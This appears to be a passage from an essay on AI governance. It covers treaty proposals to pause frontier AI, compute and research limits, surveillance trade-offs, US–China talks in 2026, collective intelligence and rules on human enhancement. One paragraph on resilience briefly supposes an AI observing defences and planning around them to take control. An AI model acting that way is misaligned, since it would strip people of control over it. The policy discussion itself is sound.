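Governments could respond by lowering the limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that most assume regular revisions. But if algorithms kept improving at the present rate, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, although they dislike the idea. If their restrictions cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from 3 times to 1.2 times, the computing limit would last about as long as a child takes to grow up and learn a profession.

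Theoretical research would be hard to police, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen gives, and AI systems may soon do much of it themselves. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate a large part of AI development, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That moment may be close. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software. Writing code is only part of research, but a treaty that would have been enough in 2025 may already need more intrusive controls.

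### Who would hold the power?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known account of how far such controls might have to go. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is much better than ours at preventing crime and settling disputes between countries. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

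To show what protection from a black ball might require, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag". Officers would watch for anyone who seemed to be making a weapon. He does not recommend building this system now, and he accepts that a tyrant could use it to stay in power forever.

Today's frontier AI is much easier to police than Bostrom's microwave bomb because it needs enormous data centres. Governments can monitor the chips without monitoring most people. Judging by the table above, however, this advantage will disappear unless research slows down. Avoiding surveillance of everyone may therefore require close surveillance of a few thousand researchers, which would be a serious restriction on scientific freedom but a much smaller one than Bostrom's.

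Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their system, but they argue that the AI race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This should convince someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away has less reason to agree, because the system would certainly reduce freedom in order to prevent a loss of freedom that might never happen.

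The treaty would also concentrate power. At first only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, so two governments would make decisions for more than eight billion people and judge when the danger was over. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would be harder to abuse, but a country that wanted to race could easily leave by declining to renew.

### Preparing for the damage

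Some experts would rather prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents than try to stop a technology from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would create single points of failure, while resilience helps whichever danger arises. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is assembling a virus, and hospitals can practise working without their computers. None of this requires rivals to agree, and most of it would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

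Scher and colleagues support such work but consider it insufficient. Some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and biological weapons may be one example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may for a time use AI to find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for.

Resilience works best when the damage is limited and people still control the repairs. A country can lose a tenth of its hospital computers for a week and recover. If a machine tried to take control, and could observe each defence and plan around it, resilience might delay it but would not restore human control afterwards. Resilience is useful against criminals and accidents, including those that Kapoor and colleagues expect during a slow transition, but offers little protection against the takeover that worries Christiano.

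### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has agreed to stop or limit the training of advanced AI, but the idea has moved quickly towards the political mainstream. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. Giansiracusa's "zero chance" now looks too pessimistic, although company leaders have signed warnings before and then kept racing.

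Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would also pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. It would need the signature of President Trump, who told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that his administration has worked on a milder plan to vet the most advanced models before companies release them widely.

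Amodei wants Congress to go further. His proposals, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include compulsory testing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. That limit is aimed at the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, in Shenzhen, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has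 explained how this will work. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". The two countries' agreements so far do not limit what anyone may build, but they resemble the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which begins with transparency and trust-building measures. Arms control has often started this way, though usually with more time available.

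### Institutions that think

Better governance may itself be a way of making humanity more intelligent. In a November 2025 talk, described in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies and, more recently, corporations. These groups do things together that none of their members could do alone. His example is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Managers told factory workers how their own task fitted into the whole process, and the workers then found improvements that nobody above them would have noticed.

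He also praises Polis, a tool that Taiwan's government has used in public debates. People vote on one another's short statements, and the software shows which statements win support from groups that otherwise disagree. This matters for AI because a majority may want a limit on it without realising that their opponents want one too.

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, had a similar idea in 1962. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* he treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, in which improving any part could help the person solve harder problems. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much more slowly people wrote with it. His laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968. He wanted each group to use its new tools to build better ones, a slow, human version of the intelligence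 explosion Good described.

Psychologists disagree about how much a group's performance depends on the way its members work together. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, but their members' average intelligence only weakly predicted how well they did. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and took turns to speak. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined data on 1,356 groups and also found that the way members collaborated mattered more than their individual skill. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found in three studies that individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. All these studies used short tasks, mostly with strangers, so they are weak evidence about research teams that work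 together for years.

Good organisation also can't supply understanding that every member lacks. If nine people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 65 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 83 per cent of the time. If the question is misleading and each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that judging an alignment plan is like the misleading question. Deciding whether to build a machine that its own makers call dangerous seems much more like the question that each voter will probably get right.

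The corporations Weyl describes are also the ones racing to build AI. They are very good at reaching their goals, and their leaders have warned that the result could be a disaster. So a society full of intelligent institutions can still need rules for how they compete.

### Who governs augmentation?

Governments already restrict the genetic methods much more tightly than they restrict AI. Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. A court sentenced him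 to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, its American counterpart and an industry group called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They argued that the methods were not safe enough and had little medical justification. If scientists waited until 2035 and succeeded immediately, the first enhanced children would turn 20 in about 2056.

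Repeated selection in the laboratory might escape some of these laws, because it rearranges existing DNA without editing it. But other rules would still apply. British clinics, for example, may use only eggs and sperm from a person's ovaries or testes, which rules out any grown from stem cells.

Brain technology has mainly had to satisfy the ordinary rules for medical devices. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It advises governments to protect mental privacy, treat brain data as sensitive, require clear consent, and discourage non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing. It also warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, but governments can write it into law.

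Governments wrote these rules to protect patients, children and workers, and did not consider whether enhanced people might reduce the danger from AI. That was reasonable, since the benefit is speculative and the medical risks are real. But people who favour both a pause on AI and strong genetic enhancement want much stricter laws on computing, where the rules are now loose, and more permissive laws on embryos, which most countries have rejected.

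### What is a pause for?

Benson-Tilsen considers a pause on AI a top priority, but he asks what people should do once they have one. He expects theoretical research to continue during a pause, adding to the knowledge needed to build AGI. He compares a pause with no further plan to bailing out a leaking boat without mending the hull, since the leaks will eventually let in water faster than anyone can bail.

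He therefore looks for "outs", the card players' term for the few cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. He doesn't count on people of present ability to solve alignment quickly, which he compares to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in 15 years. He considers strong amplification an out because it could produce people able to solve the problem. If alignment were too hard even for them, they might find a way to keep a stricter ban in force, reduce the material needs that tempt people to build AGI, or develop the next generation of enhancement.

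He adds that bringing a single solution forward by one year is worth as much as making the pause last one year longer. A simple calculation supports this. If a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each year, and the solution takes *T* years, the chance that the pause lasts long enough is (1 − *h*)^*T*. When *h* is small, this depends almost entirely on *h* × *T*. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of collapse and a solution that takes 35 years, the pause has a 49 per cent chance of lasting long enough. Halving either number raises that to 70 per cent. If nothing improves during the pause, the solution never arrives, so *T* is infinite and the pause eventually fails, however well governments enforce it.

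But a pause could also give ordinary researchers longer to work on alignment, and whether they need help depends on how hard alignment is. Muehlhauser guessed that they would need 50 to 150 years. If a pause has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 150. If enhanced researchers started after 30 years and finished in ten more, the pause would have to last 40 years, and the chance of that is 45 per cent. Amplification would then be a modest help if alignment is fairly hard and close to indispensable if it is extremely hard, as Benson-Tilsen believes.

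Institutions could improve too, and in less time than children take to grow up. Governments could learn to verify each other's claims about chips, which would reduce *h* directly. A ban also doesn't always need a way out to last. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that didn't require people to become smarter. Even a pause that eventually fails is worth having. At a 2 per cent yearly chance of collapse, it would last 50 years on average, long enough for most of today's adults to live out their lives. Bostrom would point out, however, that they might have lived much longer with a superintelligence's help.

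Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore a good reason to use a pause well, and amplification is one of several ways to do that. Amplification depends on a pause more than the reverse, because on most current forecasts enhanced children would grow up too late to help unless governments first slowed AI down. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose could provide the necessary decades, and their outline doesn't prevent biologists from using them.

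Combining a pause with human augmentation would be harder politically. The call to prohibit superintelligence has support from evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope, and the Catholic Church opposes even ordinary IVF. Many of the other signatories want to keep the future human and may see engineered children as another threat to that. If campaigners presented a pause as a chance to create more intelligent people, they could lose some of the supporters they need to achieve it.
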